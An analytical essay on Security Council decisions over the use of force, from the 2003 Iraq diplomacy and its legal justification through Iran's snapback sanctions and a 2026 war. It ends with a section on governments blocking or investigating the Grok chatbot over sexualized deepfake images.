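- Iraq would surrender its remaining anthrax and account for the rest.
- It would hand over its mobile biological laboratories.
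- It would destroy all its Al Samoud 2 missiles.
- It would explain its drone programmes.

Some of the tests assumed that Iraq had things nobody had found. Tim Dowse, a Foreign Office official, warned that if Iraq denied having the mobile laboratories, Britain probably could not prove that they existed. Hans Blix reminded Greenstock that the inspectors still had no clear evidence of any weapons of mass destruction. France's ambassador objected that Iraq could not hand over weapons that did not exist. The objection was sound, since American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

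An American official worried instead that Iraq would pass the tests fairly easily and the United States would feel no safer. Blair told Blix that if Iraq met the tests, inspections could continue. But Greenstock warned London that Britain might have to accept the result "even if the US was not in the same position". Iraq would therefore have had an assurance from only one of the two governments preparing to attack it.

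The Latin American governments also wanted more time. Fox asked for 45 days, and Bush refused. Blair suggested 24 March, but Lagos thought nobody would take such a short deadline seriously.

On 14 March Lagos published a Chilean plan that kept most of the British tests, dropped the public statement by Saddam and gave Iraq up to three weeks. The inspectors would report on the results, and the Council would decide what to do. Greenstock and his American and Spanish colleagues had agreed that morning that leaving the decision to the Council was "completely unacceptable". Washington pressed Chile to drop the plan, and by the end of the day it had failed. A Chilean official told the British that the Americans had pressed Chile harder over this plan than they ever had to win its vote for the original draft.

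The two sides might have compromised on a deadline between ten days and three weeks, but they could not agree on who would decide whether to go to war when it expired. They had left that question open in Resolution 1441.

### Chirac's interview

In a television interview on 10 March, Chirac said that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances", since it saw no case for war "this evening". He also said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. John Holmes, the British ambassador in Paris, told the Iraq Inquiry that there was "genuine ambiguity" about what Chirac had meant. Holmes understood him to be rejecting the text then under discussion.

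Blair told Bush the next day that the remarks gave "some cover" for ending the effort at the UN. On 14 March Chirac telephoned Blair and said that France would consider shortening the 120 days it had in mind for inspections, though he still refused any automatic use of force. Blair agreed that their foreign ministers should talk. According to the diary of Alastair Campbell, his director of communications, Blair told Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, "to concede nothing".

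Blair and Straw later argued that they could have won Chile and Mexico if France had been less emphatic. Greenstock agreed that Chirac had done damage, since the undecided governments saw little point in taking an unpopular position for a resolution that France would veto. But Greenstock had put the chance of success at only a quarter to a third from the start, and Chile had its own objections to the deadline and to giving up the Council's decision. The resolution was already likely to fail, and Chirac probably made its failure certain.

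### Withdrawing the draft

Blair's chief of staff had argued in February for holding a vote even at the risk of losing it, because a refusal to vote would "hole us below the waterline". Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought the worst outcome would be to lose a vote and then go to war. Greenstock came to a similar view for legal reasons, advising on 11 March that a defeat would make it harder to claim that the UN had implicitly authorized the invasion.

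By 13 March Bush and Blair were discussing a timetable under which they would withdraw the draft on 17 March, Bush would give Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the war would begin after a vote in the House of Commons. British diplomats kept negotiating in public, and Greenstock said later that he had not known the two leaders had already given up. Blair did not tell his cabinet about the strategy either, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, 8 to 20 March 2003*, another part of the Inquiry's report.

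On 17 March Britain and the United States announced that they would not put the draft to a vote, and Bush issued the ultimatum. The House of Commons approved military action the next day. Because the Council never voted, the sponsors could blame France for the draft's failure without revealing how few members supported it.

### Germany and Turkey

Germany had no veto, but it held an elected seat and had long been one of Washington's main allies. It had helped pay for the 1991 Gulf War. Its foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told Straw on 25 February that Germany could not vote for a text that would lead directly to war. He argued that containment was working and that an invasion would increase terrorism. On 5 March he joined the French and Russian foreign ministers in declaring that they would not allow a resolution authorizing force to pass.

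The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and had offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid. Turkish public opinion was strongly against the war. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of admitting the troops, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell three votes short of the required majority of those present. The main invasion therefore had to come from Kuwait.

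Germany's refusal made it harder for the sponsors to reach nine votes, and Turkey's closed a route American planners had counted on, but neither ally stopped the war.

### The revival argument

Without a new resolution, Britain had to find legal authority for the war in old ones. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, explained the revival argument in a secret memorandum to Blair, Goldsmith's *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March* (2003). It has four steps:

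1. In Resolution 678 (1990), the Council authorized force to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 (1991), it set the conditions of the ceasefire, including disarmament. This suspended the authorization without ending it, and no later resolution ended it.
3. A material breach of those conditions destroys the basis of the ceasefire and brings the authorization back into effect.
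4. In Resolution 1441 (2002), the Council found Iraq in material breach, gave it a last chance, and decided in advance that any failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach. Iraq did not cooperate fully, so states could use force once the Council had met to discuss the matter.

Britain and the United States disagreed about the third step. The American government held that a breach was an objective fact, which any state could judge for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. Britain held that only the Council could judge whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms seriously enough, because the Council had set them. Britain therefore depended on Resolution 1441 much more than the United States did.

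The main reply to the revival argument is that only the Council may decide whether force can resume. Goldsmith gave three reasons for reading Resolution 1441 that way. First, the resolution required reports of Iraqi breaches to go to the Council "for assessment", which suggests that the Council had to judge how serious they were. Second, the Council was to meet "in order to secure international peace and security", and deciding how to do so is its main task under the Charter. Third, if the Council had no decision to make, the meeting would be a formality, and war could follow even if an overwhelming majority of members opposed it.

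Supporters of the argument relied on the negotiating history, above all the choice of "consider" over "decide". Goldsmith found this persuasive but poorly documented. His evidence that France had knowingly accepted the American reading was "a couple of telegrams" and the word of American officials.

The first step of the revival argument is also open to question. The phrase about restoring peace "in the area" is broad enough to cover a later war over weapons, but few of the governments that voted in 1990 to free Kuwait can have expected it to be used that way twelve years after the country's liberation. Goldsmith acknowledged that most academic lawyers did not accept the argument.

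### Goldsmith's advice, from January to 17 March

In mid-January Goldsmith had told Blair that a further resolution would be necessary. By the end of February, after meeting American officials in Washington, he thought there was a "reasonable case" for doing without one. He put this in writing on 7 March, but still called a new resolution "the safest legal course" and warned that a court "might well conclude" that one was required.

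The memorandum also warned that Britain would need hard evidence that Iraq was not cooperating, and that the inspectors' views would matter a great deal. Goldsmith found no legal basis for disregarding an unreasonable veto, which Blair had publicly suggested Britain might do. The force would have to be proportionate to disarming Iraq, so removing Saddam could be a means to that end but not the objective.

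British military commanders and civil servants wanted a clearer answer before going to war. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that, on balance, the "better view" was that the invasion would be lawful without a further resolution, according to the Inquiry's chapter *Advice on the legal basis for military action*. The wording of Resolution 1441 had not changed in the previous six days, and the inspectors had issued no damning new report. Goldsmith may have settled his doubts on reflection, but his conclusion came just as the government lost hope of a further resolution, which would have made the question unnecessary.

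This conclusion depended on Iraq having committed further breaches. On 14 March Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that it had. A private secretary replied the next day that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on, and found that he had not asked for advice about it.

On 17 March Goldsmith gave the House of Lords a short written statement of the legal basis for war, which omitted the doubts in his longer advice of 7 March. Gordon Brown at the Treasury and Clare Short at international development, whose departments the war directly concerned, had not seen that advice when the cabinet met on 13 March. Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision to go to war. On 18 March the barristers Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy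 published an opinion that an attack without a new resolution would break international law. MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) reproduced the opinion.

### The Chilcot findings

John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led the Iraq Inquiry, which reported in July 2016. The inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, which it thought only a recognized court could settle. But in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), he called the way the government had reached its legal conclusion "far from satisfactory". He said ministers should have asked Goldsmith to explain in writing how, without a majority in the Council, Blair could decide that Iraq was in further breach. A cabinet committee and then the full cabinet should, in his view, have discussed the answer.

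The Inquiry also found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. Saddam posed no imminent threat, and governments could have adapted and continued containment for some time. Blair and Straw had said they were upholding the Security Council's authority, but Chilcot concluded that Britain was "undermining" it, since most members wanted inspections to continue.

Blair argued that if governments make a demand, threaten force and then fail to act, nobody will believe their next threat. That danger is real, and Iraq had exploited the Council's hesitation for years. But it does not entitle two or three members to enforce the Council's demands against the wishes of the rest. The majority in March 2003 was asking for more inspections under the same demands.

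### The coalition of 2003

The invasion force was smaller than that of 1991 and came from far fewer countries. The figures for 2003 are approximate.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote on the war | 12–2, one abstention | None |
| American troops | 541,400 | 250,000 |
| British troops | 45,400 | 46,000 |
| Other troops | Large forces from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, France, Syria and Morocco, among others | 2,000 from Australia and 200 from Poland |
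| Allied pledges to the United States | $54 billion, almost nine tenths of the extra cost | No comparable fund |

Britain sent about as many troops to both wars, but other countries contributed less to the second. No Arab army took part in the invasion, and Saudi Arabia, Japan and Germany did not offer to cover American costs as they had in 1991.

The United States fought with few partners but still took Baghdad in less than a month. The missing support mattered more during the occupation. The Congressional Research Service later put American spending on the war at about $800 billion by 2011, and American taxpayers bore this without the help they had received in 1991. Chilcot reported that the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, most of them civilians, and displaced more than a million people.

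### A model of preventive war

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that a government could rationally have started this war even though Iraq was not building a nuclear weapon. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to invest in such a weapon, and a stronger state decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If the stronger state could see everything, it would threaten to attack as soon as work began. The weaker state would believe the threat and never start, however much power the weapon would have given it.

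When the stronger state cannot see what its rival is doing, its threat to attack no longer works reliably. The weaker state may be tempted to build in secret, and the stronger state may attack on suspicion. Some of these attacks hit a state that was building nothing, and Debs and Monteiro call these "mistaken" wars. The underlying problem is that the weaker state cannot credibly promise not to build in secret.

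A simplified calculation shows how little evidence such a war may require. Let *W* be the stronger state's loss from attacking, *S* its loss if its rival gets the weapon, and *p* the chance that the rival is building it. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *S*, so attacking has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *W*/*S*. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Cost of war (*W*) | Loss if the rival gets the weapon (*S*) | Attack if *p* is above |
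|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before September 2001 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Iraq after September 2001 | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| North Korea | 90 | 60 | Never |
| Iraq, with a long occupation | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Debs and Monteiro use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to explain the timing of the invasion. After the attacks, American leaders feared that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists, which raised *S*, and they no longer trusted their intelligence agencies to give warning. North Korea was closer to having a bomb, but it could do terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons, so a war there would have been far more destructive. North Korea also had less to gain from a bomb, since the United States already had few options against it.

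The political scientist Spaniel objects that the model fits badly with the last weeks before the war. Inspectors make cheating slower and more expensive by closing off the cheapest places to do it, and Iraq became much more forthcoming once 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait. Spaniel argues that if uncertainty had caused the war, Washington should have tried to negotiate at that point.

Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports were ambiguous to the end, and that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that there were no weapons programmes, the fear of missing a later attempt might have been enough to cause war. But ElBaradei had just told the Council that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme. If even that could not reduce the fear enough, no inspection result could have prevented the war. The model would still hold, but uncertainty about Iraq's actual programmes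 would explain much less of the war.

### Misperception, security and hegemony

David Lake, whose account Debs and Monteiro were answering, puts more weight on misperception. He doubts that secrecy and broken promises can explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular, because both are constant features of world politics. As Debs and Monteiro summarise his argument, Washington neglected to find out what the war would cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were and sent mixed signals because he was also addressing Iran and his enemies at home.

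The last row of the table shows why the first of these errors matters. A government that expects an easy war will attack on a slight suspicion, whereas one that expects a long occupation needs much stronger evidence. Chilcot found that Britain underestimated the consequences of the invasion even though the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and terrorism in Iraq had each been identified beforehand. The model can describe how a government acts on its estimates, but Lake is right that we also need to explain why the estimates were so poor.

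*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts two decades of research into a security school and a hegemony school. Security scholars, including the historian Melvyn Leffler as well as Debs and Monteiro, argue that the Bush administration sincerely feared Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists. Hegemony scholars such as Ahsan Butt treat that threat as a pretext for a war to preserve American dominance. They point to views that officials such as Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz held long before 2001.

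The two schools disagree partly about evidence. Most of the American documents remain closed, and according to Stieb the security school largely trusts what policymakers have said about their motives unless something clearly contradicts it. The hegemony school replies that policymakers have every reason to hide ideological motives. The two explanations can also overlap, since a government may see the same state as both a danger and an obstacle to its power.

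The two schools also disagree about whether the diplomacy of 2002 and 2003 was a real attempt to avoid war. Bush's impatience in March suggests that by then it was not. According to Chilcot, Bush lost faith in inspections in December 2002, and on 11 March he told Blair, "We know he's not going to disarm." But a leader who feared Iraq's weapons and one who wanted Saddam gone for other reasons could both have said that. Either would also have had reason to reject Chile's plan, which might have left Saddam in power with the Council's approval.

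## When the Council authorized action and when it did not

The Security Council authorized a war against Iraq in 1990 and never expressly did so again, although it kept finding Iraq in breach of its obligations for twelve years. Differences among its main decisions suggest why.

### Six decisions compared

The table lists opposition only from permanent members. The times run from whatever event prompted each decision.

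| Decision | Violation | Permanent members opposed | Cost of acting | Aim | What the Council granted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Open invasion | None, though the Soviet Union hesitated and China abstained | A major war | Free Kuwait, though the text was broader | Authorization of force | 17 weeks from the invasion |
| April 1991 | The same invasion, and past use of chemical weapons | None | Little, since the war was over | Disarm Iraq under its existing government | Binding terms, inspectors and a continued embargo | 5 weeks from the end of the fighting |
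| January 1993 | Open threats to UN flights | None | Brief air strikes by three members | Restore the flights | Findings of breach and warnings, with no vote on force | 5 days from the first warning to the first strike |
| December 1998 | Disputed, since most inspections had gone ahead | China and Russia | Four days of bombing and the loss of inspections | Officially limited, but Washington wanted a new Iraqi government | Nothing | Bombing began a day after the inspectors' report |
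| November 2002 | Clear on access, unproven on weapons | China, France and Russia, to automatic force | Little, since the vote sent nobody to war | Disarm Iraq | A finding of breach, stronger inspections and a final warning | 8 weeks from Bush's speech |
| March 2003 | Disputed, with Iraq's cooperation improving | China, France and Russia | Invasion and occupation | Remove the government | Nothing, since the sponsors withdrew their draft | 3 weeks from the first draft |

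The Council usually condemned Iraq for a clear violation, as it did in November 1998, but a violation alone was not enough for it to authorize force. It authorized force only once, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, when no permanent member would use its veto to protect Iraq and the United States had publicly limited its aim.

The Council did not authorize force when permanent members opposed it, which follows almost automatically from their veto. The 2002 vote on Resolution 1441 is more informative, because China, France and Russia supported the resolution when they could warn Iraq and send inspectors without committing themselves to a war.

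Quick action was a poor sign that the Council agreed. The Council took longest over the 1990 authorization, the most demanding request it granted. Action came fastest in 1993 and 1998, when the attackers did not wait for a vote.

### Approval as a signal of limited aims

The United States could have beaten Iraq in 1991 without the UN. According to Thompson, the coalition was even a military burden, and Washington went to the Council for political reasons. Other governments feared that the Americans would occupy Iraq or keep large forces in the region. A promise to leave would have reassured few of them, because a government that planned to stay would have made the same promise.

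Thompson argues that going through the Council made the United States' promise of limited aims believable because it had to give up options, bargain over wording, wait, and let critical governments watch what it did. Suppose, hypothetically, that foreign support is worth 30 points to the United States. Accepting the Council's limits loses it 10 points if it only wants to free Kuwait, but 50 if it wants to occupy Iraq. It then gains from going to the Council only if its aim is limited, so other states can infer the aim from the choice.

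Foreign publics are the other audience in Thompson's account. Most people know little about distant crises and have little reason to study them, so they can use the Council's vote as a shortcut. Thompson takes this idea from research on the US Congress, which found that legislators learn more from a committee with varied views than from one full of enthusiasts. Outsiders learn very little from the approval of a coalition of volunteers, because it resembles a committee of enthusiasts, and more from the approval of the Council, whose fifteen members have different interests.

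The behaviour of several governments in 1990 fits this account. Egypt and Turkey urged James Baker to seek resolutions that would protect them from opposition at home. President Mitterrand thought the Charter's article on self-defence was a sufficient legal basis, but told Baker that "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers". A day after the war began, Egypt's foreign minister said he was confident that its purpose was to free Kuwait and not to destroy Iraq.

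A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a resolution "gives us something to work with domestically", and that Turkey did not have one in 2003. The Turkish parliament rejected the American troops so narrowly that a resolution could have changed the result even if it had swayed opinion only slightly.

The polling evidence on whether Council authorization raises public support for force is mixed. About 70 per cent of Western Europeans supported intervention in the first Gulf War, compared with 19 per cent of Europeans in January 2003. But the earlier poll dates from October 1990, a month before the Council authorized force, so the authorization cannot explain the higher support. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait may explain much of it.

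A comparison within the January 2003 survey is more useful. Supporters of an American intervention without UN approval outnumbered opponents in only one of thirty European countries. Supporters of their own country taking part in the war if the Council approved it outnumbered opponents in fifteen, even though taking part meant accepting more risk. In the other fifteen, supporters did not outnumber opponents even with the Council's approval.

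Many scholars offer a simpler explanation, that people support a war the Council has approved because they consider it legitimate. Thompson doubts this. In 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates in 1990, only one speaker used the word "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to praise the Council or its resolutions. In France, 75 per cent approved of using force in October 1990, but only 42 per cent wanted French forces to take part. Thompson attributes the gap to self-interest, reasoning that people who felt a duty to support a legitimate war should also have wanted their country to take part. This standard is demanding, because people can think a war is right and still not want their own soldiers to die in it.

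Thompson's account fits the contrast between 1990 and 2003 well. *Channels of Power* (Thompson 2010) extended it to the whole period, including the years of sanctions and inspections. The decisions to bypass the Council are harder to use as a test, because Thompson allows that a powerful state may act alone when it expects little political damage or finds the Council's limits too restrictive. Unless someone measures the expected damage beforehand, almost any decision to act alone will fit one of these two exceptions.

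### Approval as a bargain among powerful states

Since the Gulf War, governments have acted as if failing to get the Council's approval for a war would harm them. In an article on why the Council's approval of force carries political weight, Voeten (2005) argues that this is puzzling if the Council's authority comes from law or morality, because the Council applies the law inconsistently and its members vote according to their interests. In Voeten's view, governments look to the Council to learn whether the strongest state is going further than the other powers will tolerate, not to get an impartial judgement.

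No government can easily restrain the United States alone, and each would rather leave the job to others. If the Council refuses to approve a war, governments all learn at once that the other powers object, and they can withhold troops, bases or money together. Council approval lets them cooperate without worrying that they are helping Washington to dominate them. The United States accepts some restraint in return for that cooperation.

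Thompson and Voeten both treat Council approval as reassurance, but they differ over whose vote provides it. Thompson emphasizes the variety of the Council's members, which should make the elected ones important. Voeten gives most weight to the consent of the states best able to resist. The events of March 2003 support Voeten's account, since the undecided members did not commit while the permanent members disagreed. The decisive bargaining in 2002 was also among permanent members, namely the United States, France and Russia.

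The restraint was nevertheless weak. Most Council members opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the United States and Britain went ahead anyway. Other governments contributed far less than in 1991, which is consistent with Voeten's account, but they did little to punish the invaders, and the Council soon lifted the embargo on occupied Iraq. Washington could reasonably conclude that if it acted without approval, it would get less help but would not face organized resistance.

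### What a Council seat is worth

The United States also tried to win votes with favours, and aid records suggest that this practice extended well beyond Iraq. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) examined American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. It compared each country's aid during its two-year terms on the Council with its aid at other times, adjusting for yearly worldwide changes and regional trends. Because each country is compared with itself, the tendency of elected members to be larger or better connected than other states does not bias the comparison.

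They also sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the UN and the Security Council, because if aid buys votes, it should rise most when votes matter most. A country campaigns for its seat years ahead and cannot know whether its term will coincide with a crisis.

| Years on the Council | Estimated change in US aid | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| All | +59% | 10 per cent level |
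| Busiest third | +169% | 5 per cent level |
| Middle third | +54% | Not significant |
| Quietest third | −8% | Not significant |

The percentages come from a model of the logarithm of aid, in which the estimated effect of membership for all years is 0.466. Because *e* to the power 0.466 is about 1.59, this corresponds to about 59 per cent more aid. An estimate is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. By this standard, the evidence is good for the busiest years and weaker for the average across all years.

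The typical developing country gained about $16 million a year in aid, or $45 million in the busiest years. Aid was no higher than normal in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back. A permanent improvement in relations with Washington would not produce that pattern.

Controlling for income per head lowers the estimate for the busiest years to about 110 per cent, but also removes a quarter of the observations. The estimate is about 133 per cent when 1990 and 1991 are excluded, so the result does not depend on the Gulf War alone.

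Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent on average, too little to distinguish from chance, but by about half in the busiest years. The increase came mainly from UNICEF, which an American had always led. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later study of actual Council votes between 1960 and 2015, finds that Washington can also reward a government's vote indirectly, through loans from the International Monetary Fund, when Americans would object to helping that government openly.

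Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether the extra aid changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote. The aid may have partly rewarded governments that already agreed with Washington.

Lack of money was also unlikely to have been the obstacle in 2003. A gain of $45 million is tiny beside the cost of a war, so Washington could have afforded to offer much more, but the undecided governments also had to consider their voters and a likely French veto. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation, based on voting rules alone, that gives each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the power in the Council and each elected member less than 0.2 per cent. When no permanent member intends to veto, as in 1990, elected members matter more and favours are more likely to affect the outcome.

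### The limits of six linked decisions

The table cannot show which condition mattered most. Suppose each decision is classified by whether the violation was clear, whether permanent members opposed force, whether acting required a large effort, and whether the aim was limited. These conditions can combine in sixteen ways, but the six decisions cover only five, because 1991 and 1993 have the same combination. In both cases where the violation was disputed, permanent members opposed force and Washington wanted a new Iraqi government. We therefore cannot tell from these cases whether doubts about the evidence, ties to Iraq or fear of American aims did most to stop the Council.

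The six decisions were also not independent of one another. All of them concerned the same target and the same leading power. Governments had seen how broadly the United States read the 1990 authorization, so in 1998 and 2002 they insisted on assurances that force would not be automatic. The 1998 bombing left Iraq without inspectors, which created much of the uncertainty in 2002.

The record also leaves out authorizations that governments never requested. Sponsors rarely put forward a draft they expect to lose, which helps explain why most Council resolutions pass unanimously. A government that expected a veto in 1998 could skip the vote and leave no evidence of how members would have voted.

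### Iran and the sanctions that no veto could stop

Iran is a test case with different rules. In 2015 it agreed with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Resolution 2231.

The negotiators had to plan for Iran breaking the deal. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the UN's sanctions, so Resolution 2231 set out a different procedure, which became known as "snapback". Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which started a thirty-day period. The old sanctions would return automatically at the end of that period unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place (UN News, 2025). Russia and China could not block the sanctions by voting no, but Britain,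 France or the United States could restore them by vetoing continued relief.

Unlike Iraq, which faced the reverse veto, Iran received sanctions relief first and would lose it only if another party complained. Resolution 2231 also set an end date, 18 October 2025, after which the power to restore sanctions would lapse. The written terms gave Iran a much better assurance than Iraq had, but they did not bind the United States to the deal. President Donald Trump withdrew in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions even though Iran was complying. In 2019, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

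Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, according to the resulting draft resolution, reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library. Two months earlier, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The three European governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed serious negotiations. Iran and the IAEA signed an inspection agreement in Cairo on 9 September, but the Europeans did not think it went far enough.

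The United States, Britain and France pressed South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, to hold the vote before world leaders arrived for the General Assembly, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

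A week later, China and Russia proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months to allow more talks. The draft failed, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions. France's ambassador said Iran would not disclose where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and called disclosure "a minimal demand". Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected that the draft set no precise conditions for Iran, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

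The UN sanctions on Iran returned on the evening of 27 September in New York. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the restored resolutions also banned Iran from enriching uranium and developing missiles. Britain's ambassador said every UN member had to comply. Russia's ambassador replied that "there will be no snapback", and Iran called the procedure void and moved to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA.

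Resolution 2231 therefore kept a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but it did not ensure that governments would enforce them. Russia and China, both permanent members, disputed that the sanctions had been restored. The measures lacked their support from the first day, whereas support for the embargo on Iraq had taken years to decline.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating over the nuclear programme, American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government said its aims included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and changing the regime. The Council had not authorized force, either in a new resolution or in those it had restored the previous September, which imposed sanctions and banned nuclear activities.

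Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases, Israel and several Arab states. On 11 March the Council voted 13 to none, with two abstentions, to adopt Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan. China and Russia did not veto it, although they had opposed sanctions on Iran six months earlier. As with Iraq, members found it easier to condemn an open attack on other states than to agree on what to do about a suspected weapons programme.

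The Council had no comparable way to judge the American attack, because the United States could veto any resolution condemning it. This is a problem for Voeten's account, because the Council can withhold approval from its strongest member but cannot formally declare that that member has gone too far. Other governments have to infer that from the Council's silence. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General and many countries individually condemned the American and Israeli strikes.

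Thompson's account fits this war somewhat better. The war was unpopular in the United States and in many other countries, and a state that also wanted to change the regime had little to gain from going to the Council, which would have tried to limit its aims. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined the fighting against Iran without the Council's approval, but only after Iran had struck their territory. However, the war is weak evidence of how Council approval affects public opinion, because it also caused a global fuel crisis that would have made almost any war unpopular.

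Iran fits the pattern of the Iraq decisions on the use of force. When powerful members protected the target and the attackers' aims went beyond disarmament, the Council did not authorize force, and the United States used it anyway. Unlike with Iraq, the Council imposed broad sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but only because both countries had accepted the procedure for imposing them ten years earlier, in a deal that also gave Iran sanctions relief.

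Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy, wrote during the war with Iran that it would have to end with a political agreement and intrusive weapons inspections, but he found it hard to imagine the Council running them as it had in Iraq. The Council's votes in 2025 support that view. All five permanent members had voted for Iraq's disarmament terms, but they could not agree whether the Council's own sanctions on Iran were in force. A new inspectorate under the Council would need China, Russia and the United States at least to acquiesce, and the United States was itself fighting Iran.

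Duelfer also doubted that the United States could run inspections without international partners. He mentioned the Board of Peace, which Trump had created, and a new organization built for the purpose, but recommended neither. On 17 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war, but it did not hold, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

Inspectors in Iran would also face worse conditions than UNSCOM did. Iraq's government obstructed inspectors, but it still controlled the country and could give them access when it chose to. In Iran, Duelfer expected destroyed records, bunkers leaking toxic agents, unexploded bombs and hostile forces that might not answer to any government. He thought inspections would need American ground troops even if the war could be fought without them.

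## What governments have done about AI developers so far

Governments have so far acted against AI products much more readily than against the research behind them. In 2025 and 2026, they blocked or restricted the chatbots Grok and DeepSeek, mostly under laws written for other purposes. They have also begun to discuss the larger dangers of AI at the Security Council and in talks between the United States and China, but these discussions have produced few commitments.

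### The blocks on Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available through his social network, X. In 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. Users found they could have Grok alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and some of the images involved children.

| Government | Date in January 2026 | Measure | Legal basis |
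|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | Tells X to remove the images and report within 72 hours | Information technology law |
| European Commission | 8 | Orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | Digital Services Act |
| Indonesia | 10 | Blocks Grok | Anti-pornography laws |
| Malaysia | 11 | Blocks Grok | Rules against obscene online content |
| United Kingdom | 12 | The media regulator, Ofcom, investigates X | Online Safety Act |
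| Philippines | 15 | Announces a block on Grok | Laws on cybercrime and child abuse |

Before Malaysia blocked Grok, its regulator sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm", according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia said it would restore access once effective safeguards were in place.

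Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could act within days without a new law about AI. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singaporean research school, points out that all three had blocked websites before over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and technical means. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the blocks, because other religious societies had the same problem but acted less aggressively.

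The European measures were slower but potentially more expensive for X. Ofcom could fine the company up to 10 per cent of its qualifying global revenue, and a court could order the site blocked. In early January the Commission only ordered X to preserve evidence, but it opened a formal investigation later that month. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that French ministers referred the images to prosecutors, Italy's data protection authority warned of possible crimes, and Australia's online safety regulator began to investigate.

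India, Britain and the Commission aimed their measures at X, the platform that spread the images. Malaysia sent a notice to xAI as well, but that notice too demanded only better safeguards on a product. No government asked xAI to stop developing its models.

The governments coordinated very little. Trajano describes separate national decisions in Southeast Asia and urges the regional organization, ASEAN, to agree on common standards. In the European Union, a shared law let national governments turn to one body, the European Commission, and Germany's media minister publicly asked it to use that law. Governments elsewhere acted in the same two weeks mainly because they had all seen the same images. As with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, they could see what was wrong without secret intelligence.

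The US government took the company's side in the dispute with Britain. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, warned that Washington would rule nothing out if Britain blocked X. Britain had only threatened a ban, although Trajano describes the argument between the two countries as one over a British ban. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would start using Grok. California's attorney general, however, opened an investigation of xAI.

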